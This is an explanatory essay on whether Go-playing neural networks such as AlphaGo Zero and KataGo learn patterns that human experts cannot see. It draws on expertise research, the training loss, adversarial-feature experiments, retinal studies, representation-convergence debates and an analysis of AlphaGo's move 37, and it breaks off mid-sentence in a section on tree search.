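# Patterns that neural networks learn and patterns that people recognise: the case of Go

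## Go, expert pattern knowledge and the networks that play it

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's knowledge of the game was stored in neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Those numbers came from example games and practice; no programmer wrote down what a good position looks like. People often say that such networks learn patterns on the board that Go experts do not see. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the game, what experts already see in it, and how the networks work.

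### The game and its patterns

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move afterwards. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points (eyes) is safe, since the opponent would have to fill both at once. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would repeat the previous position. The game ends when both players pass. The player with more territory (the empty points that their stones surround) wins, after White receives a few points for having moved second. Rule sets differ on whether captured stones or the stones still on the board count as well.

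These rules give a beginner almost no idea of how to play well. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) calls Go fundamentally a game of pattern recognition, and the vocabulary of its players supports this description. Shape is a local arrangement of stones that players recognise as efficient or inefficient. The standard example of bad shape is the empty triangle, three stones in an L with the point between the arms left empty. Away from the edge and other stones, it has seven liberties, while three stones in a straight line have eight. Players also describe stones as "light" or "heavy" and speak of *aji*, the possibilities that linger in a position. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* gives these terms as examples of concepts much harder to program than the rules.

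Other patterns unfold over several moves. A joseki is an established sequence in a corner that players consider fair to both sides. A ladder is a zigzag chase that keeps the fleeing group one move from capture. The group is captured if it reaches the edge, but escapes if it first reaches a helping stone. That stone can be on the far side of the board, so a player who looks only at the local fight can misjudge the ladder.

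Much general advice takes the form of proverbs ("the empty triangle is bad"), and some of it concerns distance from the edge. A stone on the third line is low enough to secure territory along the side. A stone on the fourth line is easier to undercut, but it has more influence towards the centre, which helps in later fights. Players traditionally considered the two roughly balanced. Pressing down on an opponent from the fifth line therefore usually gives them too much territory on the fourth. AlphaGo broke this rule with move 37 of its second game against Lee.

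Tomlin and colleagues needed exact definitions of these concepts because they wanted a computer to label positions automatically. They wrote rules for walls (four adjacent stones of one colour in a row), cuts, eyes and ladders, though they conceded that the rules might not match players' intuitions. They did not try to write rules for *sente* (roughly, the initiative) or influence, yet experts use both terms productively. A good deal of human Go knowledge therefore already consists of patterns that people recognise but cannot define, and a network should not get special credit merely for having some of its own.

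### How experts come to see patterns

The standard account of expert perception comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but pick the right ones to consider. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. From middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 back correctly on his first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage disappeared, so it had not come from a better general memory.

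Chase and Simon explained this by proposing that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, rather than single pieces. They timed the placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When players copied a position that stayed in view, the pieces they put down after a single glance were rarely more than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon used two seconds as the boundary in the memory test. Successive pieces placed within that time tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour and type, but after longer pauses such relations were about as common as expected by chance. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of just three stereotyped kinds: pawn chains, castled-king positions and clusters of pieces of one colour.

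Chase and Simon had expected every player to hold about the same number of chunks, and the master's to be larger. The master's chunks were larger at first, but he also recalled more of them, nearly eight per middle-game position against fewer than six for the others. They suggested that a master might organise chunks into a hierarchy, with small patterns inside bigger ones.

The earlier chess study was small, and its master was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, also worried that chunks had seemed smaller than they were because players could hold only so many pieces in one hand. Their new experiment, which removed that limit, supported the two-second boundary and showed that the masters' chunks were substantially larger. An earlier computer simulation had led to an estimate that expertise requires 10,000 to 100,000 chunks. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought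 2,500 might be enough if a player could recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board, but Gobet and Simon point to experiments in which mirroring or shifting a position made recall worse.

Holding's more basic objection was that recognising patterns cannot replace looking ahead. Gobet and Simon reply that this was never part of the theory. In their account, a familiar pattern suggests a move, the player imagines the move, and the new position contains patterns that suggest the next. Knowledge of patterns is also quite specific. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports work by Bilalić and colleagues in which players performed about one standard deviation of skill better in positions from openings they specialised in than in those from openings they did not play.

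In *Skilled perception in Go* (1976), the psychologist Judith Reitman applied the timing method to one Go master and one beginner, but no single length of pause divided either player's recall into consistent chunks. According to *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, by Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, she concluded that chunks in Go overlap and do not nest inside one another. This is plausible, since one stone can help a corner group live and also form part of a wall facing the centre. However, a single master is weak evidence for a difference between the games. When another researcher gave chess players Reitman's alternative task, drawing boundaries around the groups they perceived on a diagram, some of the chess chunks overlapped too. The 1973 chunks may have been separate partly because of the timing method, which divides a sequence at its pauses and so cannot put one piece in two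 groups.

Burmeister and colleagues had three very strong amateurs replay professional openings stone by stone. One turned each game into a story as the stones appeared. Another recalled what the players had been thinking and relied on joseki and shape to keep up. At least part of what they remembered was the purpose of the moves, which a drawing of the stones would not show.

Gobet and Simon report that when chess masters describe a position afterwards, they almost never mention the clusters of pieces that the memory experiments reveal. Either the clusters are too obvious to mention, or masters have no words for many of them. So a pattern's lack of a name is poor evidence that experts do not perceive it.

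### What a Go network computes

A network receives the board as a grid of numbers. One of the networks that Tomlin and colleagues studied takes seven numbers for each intersection: six record stones by colour and number of liberties, and the seventh records ko. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and commonly replaces a negative total with zero:

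a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output a is the unit's activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, a long list of numbers that is the next layer's input. In the convolutional networks common in Go, each unit takes input from only a small window of the board. Early layers can therefore respond to small local arrangements, and later layers combine these into properties of larger areas. The network applies the same weights at every location, whereas a chess master's recall gets worse when a pattern is moved. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally and uses for its output. "This white group has one liberty" could be a feature, and so could a combination of stones that nobody has remarked on.

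In Go, the policy network gives every legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win from the position. Training adjusts the networks' weights in tiny steps to improve these outputs. AlphaGo's 13-layer policy network first learned to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games, according to Scientific American. It then improved through self-play (playing against versions of itself), and the value network trained on 30 million positions from such games.

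In a real game, the program also uses tree search. It simulates candidate moves, starting with those to which the policy network assigns high probability, and uses the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. It explores promising lines further, then plays the move with the best results.

Five programs recur in the research:

- AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016) learned from human games first and from self-play afterwards.
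- AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) used no human games at all, only the rules and self-play, and combined policy and value in one network.
- AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.
- Leela Zero (2017) is an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, for which volunteers supplied the computing power.
- KataGo (2019), an open-source program by David Wu, learns more efficiently and also predicts the score and the final owner of each point.

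### Nielsen's argument about intuition

In 2016 the computer scientist Michael Nielsen argued in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that AlphaGo had captured something very like a good player's intuition. He compared it with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched huge numbers of positions and scored each with a function that its developers had built from more than 8,000 factors. For instance, the function gave a rook a lower value behind a pawn of its own colour, but reduced the penalty if the pawn could move out of the way by capturing. Nobody managed to write a comparable function for Go, because nobody could turn "good shape" into a formula. Random simulation of games, used from 2006, improved Go programs, but they stayed far below the best humans. AlphaGo learned its function through billions of small automatic adjustments,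 and Nielsen thought this ability to learn a judgement that people cannot spell out mattered far more than the match result.

Nielsen cautioned that "intuition" covers many mental activities, and that success with one kind doesn't guarantee success with another. Image networks that seemed to recognise objects very well would misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. AlphaGo also needed far more games than any human learner. Nielsen wrote that no one really understood why its policy network became good.

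The argument is convincing as a claim about function. A policy network proposes a few promising moves at each step of the search, which is roughly what chunks do for a chess master. Playing strength cannot show whether the two work alike internally, and capturing an expert's intuition is not the same as going beyond it. AlphaGo began by imitating people, so some resemblance to human judgement was to be expected. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so any overlap between its features and human concepts has to come from the game itself.

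### Four claims in one

The statement that a network sees what an expert does not bundles together four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. The network finds patterns that predict winning. Match results and the accuracy of its value estimates bear on this. Both are averages, however, and a network that is right about most positions can rely on a pattern that is badly wrong in a few.
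2. Some of those patterns match no human concept. To show this, researchers have to compare the network's features with what experts know, including what experts recognise but have no word for.
3. Some of them contradict human rules of thumb. An odd-looking move is only a start here, because the move also has to be good, and good because of the pattern in question and not something the search happened to find.
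4. The patterns are hard to read from the network. The test is to try to extract them and then check that the description predicts what the network does on new positions.

None of these follows from another. A move can break a proverb for reasons that any professional would accept on seeing the continuation, since proverbs are general advice with known exceptions. A feature without a human name might agree with every proverb. And a feature that takes researchers months to locate among the activations could turn out to represent the ladder, which Go players teach to beginners.

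## Why training need not produce human concepts

A network keeps whatever features lower its training error. One short formula defines that error for AlphaGo Zero, so it is easy to check whether training pushes the network towards the concepts that Go players use.

### What AlphaGo Zero's training rewards

AlphaGo Zero begins with random weights and plays against itself, using tree search to choose every move. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the program saves the search probabilities π and the final result z for each position s. The search probabilities reflect how often the search explored each move. In the first 30 moves of a game, a move that received 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations gets a probability of 0.75. After that, the most explored move gets practically all the probability. The result z is +1 if the player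 to move went on to win, and −1 if that player lost.

Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the following loss, in which p stands for the network's own move probabilities and v for its estimate of the result:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network outputs v = 0.6 and the player wins, the error is 0.4² = 0.16. If the player loses, it is 1.6² = 2.56, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

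The cross-entropy term, −πᵀ log p, measures how badly the network predicted the search's choice of move. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a network that gives them 0.5 each has an error of 0.69, and one that matches the search exactly has an error of 0.50, the lowest possible. The search looks ahead, so it usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone. By imitating the search, the network learns to immediately propose moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger.

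Finally, c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c = 0.0001. This penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to fit accidental details of the training games.

No term in the training loss rewards agreement with human concepts. Two networks with the same outputs and equally large weights would have the same loss, even if one computed eyes and ladders to produce those outputs and the other computed something no player would recognise.

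Some human knowledge still enters the program in other ways. Silver and colleagues built in the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the input and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They left out even the advice against filling in one's own eyes, which all earlier programs had followed. Two older self-play programs relied much more on features designed by people. NeuroGo used an architecture designed around connections, territory and eyes, while RLGO used a list of every possible 3-by-3 arrangement of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level.

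DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero's method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This fairly describes what went into training, but the network could still have rediscovered human concepts if those were the best way to reduce the loss.

### A worked example

It is simpler here to code a loss as 0 and a win as 1. Suppose the player to move wins in half of all positions. A network with no useful features can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whoever wins. If a feature picks out a group of positions with a win rate of w, the best single prediction for that group is w, and the average squared error is

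w(1 − w)² + (1 − w)w² = w(1 − w)

Suppose a named pattern, such as a wall facing an open side, divides the positions into two equal halves. Players win 60% of the positions with the pattern and 40% of those without it, so using the pattern lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose also that an unnamed combination of stones divides the same positions into halves with win rates of 70% and 30%. Using the combination instead lowers the error to 0.21, which is four times the reduction from the wall. If the network had room for only one of them, training would favour the combination. On AlphaGo Zero's scale, from −1 to +1, every error here is four times larger, but the ranking is the same.

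Real networks have room for many features, so a network can keep a useful named pattern even when a better one exists. Suppose the wall and the combination occur independently of each other among won games, and also among lost games. A network that uses both reduces the error to about 0.203, so the wall still helps a little. The wall adds nothing if the combination already carries all the information that the wall does. A human concept could therefore be missing from a network because the network has a finer version of it.

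How often a pattern comes up also matters, because training reduces the average error. Learning a pattern that turns an even game into a certain win but appears in only one position in a thousand lowers the average error by just 0.00025. This is one reason to expect the weaknesses that later attacks on Go programs exploited.

The example shows what training would do if a strong unnamed pattern existed and the network could find it, but not how many such patterns Go contains. The weight penalty and the small windows of a convolutional network also make some patterns easier to learn than others, and these are not necessarily the patterns people find easy. Silver and colleagues were surprised, for instance, that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, since people learn them as beginners. A plausible reason is that ladders can be long, and each layer passes information only a short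 distance.

### Different limits on people and networks

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and produced 29 million. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 182,500 games.

The number of games a learner sees limits which patterns it can detect. If a pattern raises the win rate from 50% to 60%, it takes roughly 100 relevant games to distinguish the effect from chance by two standard errors. A pattern that raises it to 51% needs about 10,000. A player could not verify the second pattern from personal experience, but a network can learn many such small effects and combine them.

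It might be fairer to compare the network with all Go players together. Silver and colleagues note that humankind built its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years, "collectively distilled into patterns, proverbs and books". But players have to pass this knowledge on through language, diagrams and example games. A teacher can explain that an empty triangle is bad, but would find it much harder to explain a slight preference that depends on thirty stones, each of which matters a little. A network doesn't have to explain what it has learned, because each round of training starts from the weights of the previous round. Players do pass on some things they cannot define, such as a feel for influence, so the need to teach filters human knowledge without limiting it to what they can put into words.

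Working memory also limits people. Even Chase and Simon's chess master recalled only a handful of chunks from a position. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had 256 planes in each convolutional layer of its networks. With one number per intersection in each plane, that makes 92,416 activations in a layer, all available to the next layer at once. The comparison is rough, because a player can recognise a familiar position without holding each of its parts in mind separately, and many of the 92,416 numbers will be redundant. The limit probably matters most when a player has to deliberately weigh many weak and unrelated considerations.

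People and networks may also judge a position by different measures. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) state in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaGo Zero estimates and optimises the probability of winning. In training, a win counts as +1 whether the margin is half a point or fifty points. Suppose one move leads to a half-point win 95% of the time and another leads to a twenty-point win 85% of the time. AlphaGo Zero should play the first. Human players also want to win, but they usually judge moves by counting points, so a move that gives up ten points looks like a mistake unless they can see what it gains in safety. Training a network only on wins and losses should favour features that represent how secure a lead is. It should favour features for territory only to the extent that territory helps to predict the winner.

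Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo is also trained to predict the score and which player will own each point on the board. This training directly rewards information very close to the human concept of territory. The lack of pressure towards human concepts therefore comes from AlphaGo Zero's loss and does not apply to every Go network.

### Training on patterns that people cannot see

The clearest experiment on this subject used photographs and concerned adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that Nielsen had mentioned as a weakness of image networks. Many researchers regarded them as a kind of malfunction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the changes work because they alter patterns that do help to identify objects but that people do not perceive.

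"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if it still points to the correct class on average after an adversary has made the most damaging small change allowed. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class. The loss in standard training depends only on how well the features predict, so training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. For the same reason, AlphaGo Zero's loss does not distinguish named patterns from unnamed ones.

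To test whether non-robust features were useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features matched the labels. They took an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and chose a different class, such as cat. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that made an ordinary trained network classify the picture as a cat, and they labelled the result "cat". To a person it was still obviously a dog. After changing every training image in this way, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

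The experiment used two ways of choosing the target class. In one version the choice was random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. In the other it followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be labelled "cats" and all cats "ships". The fixed rule is a much harsher test, because a network that learned from the visible objects would call the dogs in the test set cats and score close to zero. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the larger ImageNet collection.

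| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks could only have done so much better if the patterns they learned from the altered pictures were also present in ordinary photographs. The lower scores under the fixed rule suggest that misleading visible features hindered learning somewhat, but the networks still learned the other features.

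Ilyas and colleagues also took a network that had learned to resist small changes to its input, and built new training images that preserved the features this network used while making other features uninformative. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to such changes. Images built the same way from an ordinary network's features produced a network that was accurate but had almost no resistance. Different architectures gave the same results, so the new images were not just encoding one network's weights.

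Later discussion narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive features, so their explanation does not cover all adversarial examples. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that a little information from robust features had leaked into the random-label version. This leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy there, but it can't explain the fixed-rule version, where the robust features pointed to wrong answers.

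*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reviews experiments in which people guessed what label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images tested, so some of what affects networks is at least partly visible to people who know to look for it. The paper accepts that the features found by Ilyas and colleagues are useful on new data, and suggests that people miss them because of limited visual acuity or because they cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Even if superposition explains why many attacks succeed, a full account still has to explain the accuracy that these features give on normal photographs.

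The result shows that standard training can rely on predictive patterns that people do not notice, even when visible ones are available. Applying it to Go takes some care, because every stone is visible and the board has no equivalent of an imperceptible change to a pixel. A player could still miss the significance of a combination of stones, but the photographs provide no evidence about how often that happens.

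### Sex in retinal photographs

In the best-known medical case, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* reports that the networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and did moderately well on smoking. They also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which was surprising because eye doctors, who look at the same images, did not know of any way to tell sex from them. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

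Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated this result. Others have since confirmed that networks can do the task, though the accuracy varies greatly. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, compared the published figures. Poplin and colleagues had about 1.78 million training images. Another team reached 0.93 with about 174,000, while studies with a few thousand got between 0.60 and 0.75. The studies also used different patients and methods, which may account for some of the difference, but the trend fits the idea that some patterns take a very large number of examples to learn.

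Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, from the same group, had earlier tried to identify the pattern in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes and mapped the image regions that most affected its output. Such maps show where a network gets its information but not what it detects there, so the team used them only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes and measured them in new photographs. Nine were significant, and five of those were confirmed in a third set of images. Men had longer blood vessels with more nodes and more branches, greater vessel coverage in one quadrant of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

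They then tested 26 ophthalmologists, who at first did no better than chance or than non-experts. After a short training session on the new features, the doctors improved substantially. So at least some of what doctors had been unable to see was quite easy to describe once someone had found it.

It is less clear how much of Poplin's result these five differences explain. The network that Delavari and colleagues inspected had an AUC of only 0.73, and a network that scores 0.97 may well use other features too. Delavari and colleagues also discuss a team that measured about 40 retinal properties by conventional means and combined the useful ones. That team classified 77.9% of eyes correctly, well short of the best networks, and had not corrected for testing so many properties on one dataset. The features a network uses for the same task can evidently also change with the data. In the 2025 study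 of eyes with diabetic damage, the network's maps highlighted the macula (the central area of sharpest vision) in women and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men, but the maps from healthy eyes had shown no such split.

The retinal case is weaker evidence about Go experts than it looks, because ophthalmologists already know their patients' sex and have never had a reason to practise guessing it from a photograph. Go professionals spend their careers judging who is ahead, and they find out afterwards whether they were right. If they have missed a pattern, they have missed it despite far more scrutiny than anyone ever gave the length of retinal blood vessels.

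### The case for shared concepts

Some researchers expect good learners to end up with similar features however they learn, because they are all learning about the same world. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the observation that most details of a system don't affect anything far away. For example, predicting how a gas will push on a piston requires its pressure, not the position of every molecule. Many kinds of learner should therefore arrive at the same compact summaries, and according to the hypothesis these are largely the concepts people already use.

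In Go, "alive" is an obvious candidate for a concept that both people and networks would find useful. Once a corner group has two eyes, the arrangement of stones inside it has little effect on the rest of the board. "Alive" sums up nearly everything about the group that matters elsewhere, so a learner that represented each internal arrangement separately would waste effort.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different neural networks have become more similar in how they represent data. As vision models and language models grow larger, their measures of the distance between two items also agree more closely. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

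One common way to measure this agreement is to give two models the same set of items and list each item's nearest neighbours in each model. If the lists have ten neighbours each and share six on average, the overlap is 60%. The method does not require matching individual units, so it works for models with different sizes and even different kinds of input.

AlphaGo Zero is some evidence that extra demands push a network towards more generally useful features. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared separate policy and value networks with a single network that did both jobs. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but it estimated value more accurately and played much more strongly. They attribute the improvement partly to faster computation, but mainly to the two tasks pushing the network towards a common representation with several uses.

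The games also converged a good deal with human play. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. It rediscovered several human joseki, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. In chess, Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered the twelve most common human openings and often played them in training.

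However, this convergence is in moves, and two players can choose the same opening for different reasons. Human observers supplied the words "influence" and "territory" when describing the games. Differences in moves are equally hard to interpret. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. They thought AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play, but it could also have been using many of the same features and weighing them better.

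### Recent criticism of the convergence evidence

Several works from 2026 question how much the similarity measurements show. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that models learn surprisingly similar representations, but reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Researchers have also not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

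According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger models leave more room for random or spurious correlations, which may explain part of the reported convergence. If so, a comparison between two large models needs a baseline for how similar they would look by chance.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that correlation alone cannot settle what an internal state represents. In Go, for example, a unit might be active whenever there is a ladder on the board, and also in a few other positions where a group has one liberty. It might represent ladders and sometimes misfire, or it might correctly represent some broader category for which players have no word. Both descriptions fit the correlations. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses the representation in a task.

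*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects the claim about an underlying reality. On its reading of Huh and colleagues, the shared model captures how often events occur together, through the quantity

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information of a and b is zero when they occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they do so more often. One objection to the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that reality, understood as a probability distribution over events, is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is mainly a complaint about how they state the hypothesis, and accepting the objection would not change the measured similarities.

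Whether a network shares human concepts depends partly on what counts as "the same representation". *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to a shared representation up to some transform, and many methods ignore differences that a rotation would remove. Suppose one learner stores territory and influence as two separate numbers, t and f, and another stores (t + f)/√2 and (t − f)/√2. The distances between positions are the same for both learners, and each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, but only the first learner has a single number for territory. Two learners can therefore be perfectly aligned by such a measure even though their individual features represent different things.

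Most of this evidence compares models with one another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the same ideal representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them match brain activity more closely. Ilyas and colleagues provide a reason not to assume this. They trained five architectures on the altered images and found that those that learned most from the hidden patterns were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. The natural explanation is that independently trained networks learn similar non-robust features, and so converge on patterns that people do not use.

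### What the two views predict for Go

Go is in some ways a favourable case for convergence. Everyone plays by the same rules and sees the whole position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues observe that liberties depend on neighbouring points, which suits the local structure of convolutional networks. If shared concepts arise from a shared world, strong networks trained separately should all have features for liberties, eyes, life and death, and ladders, and should resemble one another more as they get stronger. Features without a name should mostly be refinements of concepts players already have, and a professional should be able to recognise them when shown suitable examples.

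The argument from the loss function is compatible with networks learning those basic concepts, since the rules make them useful to any player. But it implies that a network will also have features with no human counterpart, especially where many stones each have a small effect, or where a better chance of winning does not mean more points. Some named concepts might be missing, or appear only in mixtures, if they add nothing to other features. Different networks could also have the same unnamed features, even if people do not have them.

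Both views therefore predict that researchers will find familiar concepts inside a strong program, as they later did in AlphaZero, so such a finding does little to decide between them. Measuring how much of the network's value estimate remains unexplained after accounting for all the known human concepts would be more informative. If a large part remains, and the same unexplained features appear in separately trained networks, that would support the argument from the loss function. If professionals could readily describe those features after seeing examples, the convergence view would regain much of its support.

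## How a network comes to play a move that breaks a rule of thumb

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, is the usual example of a program recognising what professionals had missed. How well it supports that claim depends on how good the move was and which part of AlphaGo produced it.

### The move and the first reactions

Before move 37, AlphaGo, playing Black, had already departed from normal practice several times. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, traced the move to these earlier choices. At move 13, professionals would have extended along the bottom edge first, but AlphaGo built a position at the top. Move 15 was a peep, which threatens to cut enemy stones apart. Players usually save this peep for much later, and never play it without the extension at the bottom. AlphaGo came back with move 29, and in Kierulf's view move 37 made the plan work.

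Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the right side, halfway up the board. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to limit the territory below. The opponent's stone is normally on the third line and the shoulder hit on the fourth. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth.

The usual objection to this is that it gives White more points along the edge. A stone on the third line has two empty points between it and the edge, while a stone on the fourth has three. If White responds to pressure from above by extending along the line, each new stone secures roughly three points instead of two. After five such moves White has 15 points instead of 10, so Black's stones facing the centre need to be worth five points more to compensate.

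Michael Redmond, an American professional, was commentating live. According to one viewer's account in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, he put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee had gone out to smoke, and he took nearly fifteen minutes to reply after he returned. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then become an adviser to its developers. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reproduces Fan's commentary, in which he describes going from confusion to shock to delight. Wired reported from Seoul that Fan took about ten seconds to see how the move connected with the rest of the board.

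AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that AlphaGo had estimated a high chance of winning from the midway point, although the American Go E-Journal noted that professional commentators could not tell who was leading.

### How good the move was

Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) called move 37 decisive. He wrote that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

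Analysis with later programs supports the move but suggests it mattered less. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo and found that the program would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, wrote in *what was so great about move 37* that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes during move 37 and the two or three moves after it. He also thought Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other options about as good.

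The best move leaves the evaluation of a position unchanged, because that evaluation already assumes the player will find it. If Black has a 55% chance of winning with best play, the best move keeps the figure at 55% and a mistake lowers it. An estimate can rise after a player's own move only if the program had not considered the move or had rated it too low. The unchanged evaluation therefore suggests that move 37 was sound and that modern programs rate it accurately before it is played.

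A bigger problem for Hassabis's description is that AlphaGo could apparently have followed the usual advice and been about as well off. The stone did become useful later, but so do many stones, because both players plan their later moves around what is already on the board. Experienced commentators made the clearest human error when they took the move for a mistake, since it was roughly as good as anything else AlphaGo could have played.

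KataGo's evaluation is also only an estimate by a network combined with search. However, Wu says Go programs are especially good in positions like this one, where many plausible moves differ slightly in their long-term effects. They are weaker in long tactical fights that require exact calculation, where professionals still occasionally outcalculate them.

### What the figure of 1 in 10,000 measures

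Accounts of move 37 often mention a probability of 1 in 10,000. The figure comes from DeepMind's statement after the match, quoted by History of Information, that the move had that chance "of being played by a human". A caption at Google Arts & Culture also describes it as the chance of a player selecting the move.

This figure is therefore AlphaGo's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move, not the probability that the move was good or that AlphaGo would play it. AlphaGo did not get the figure by counting how often people had played the move in that position, since the position was almost certainly new.

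Each move with such a low estimate is rare, but together these moves are more common. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board are empty. Suppose that 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. A human would then play one of those 200 moves about once every 50 turns, or about twice in a long game. Most of these moves would be mistakes, but Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won, had the same estimate.

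The figure may also differ from the prior that AlphaGo's search used for the move. DeepMind did not say in its statement whether the estimate came from the policy network before or after its self-play training. The example below assumes that the prior was also 0.0001, which makes the move as hard as possible for the search to find.

### How the search can choose an unlikely move

In each simulation, the search has to choose which move to follow next. Plaat describes the general problem as a trade-off between exploitation, which means following the moves that have done best so far, and exploration, which means trying others in case they are better. AlphaGo and its successors handle it by giving every legal move a a score and following the move with the highest:

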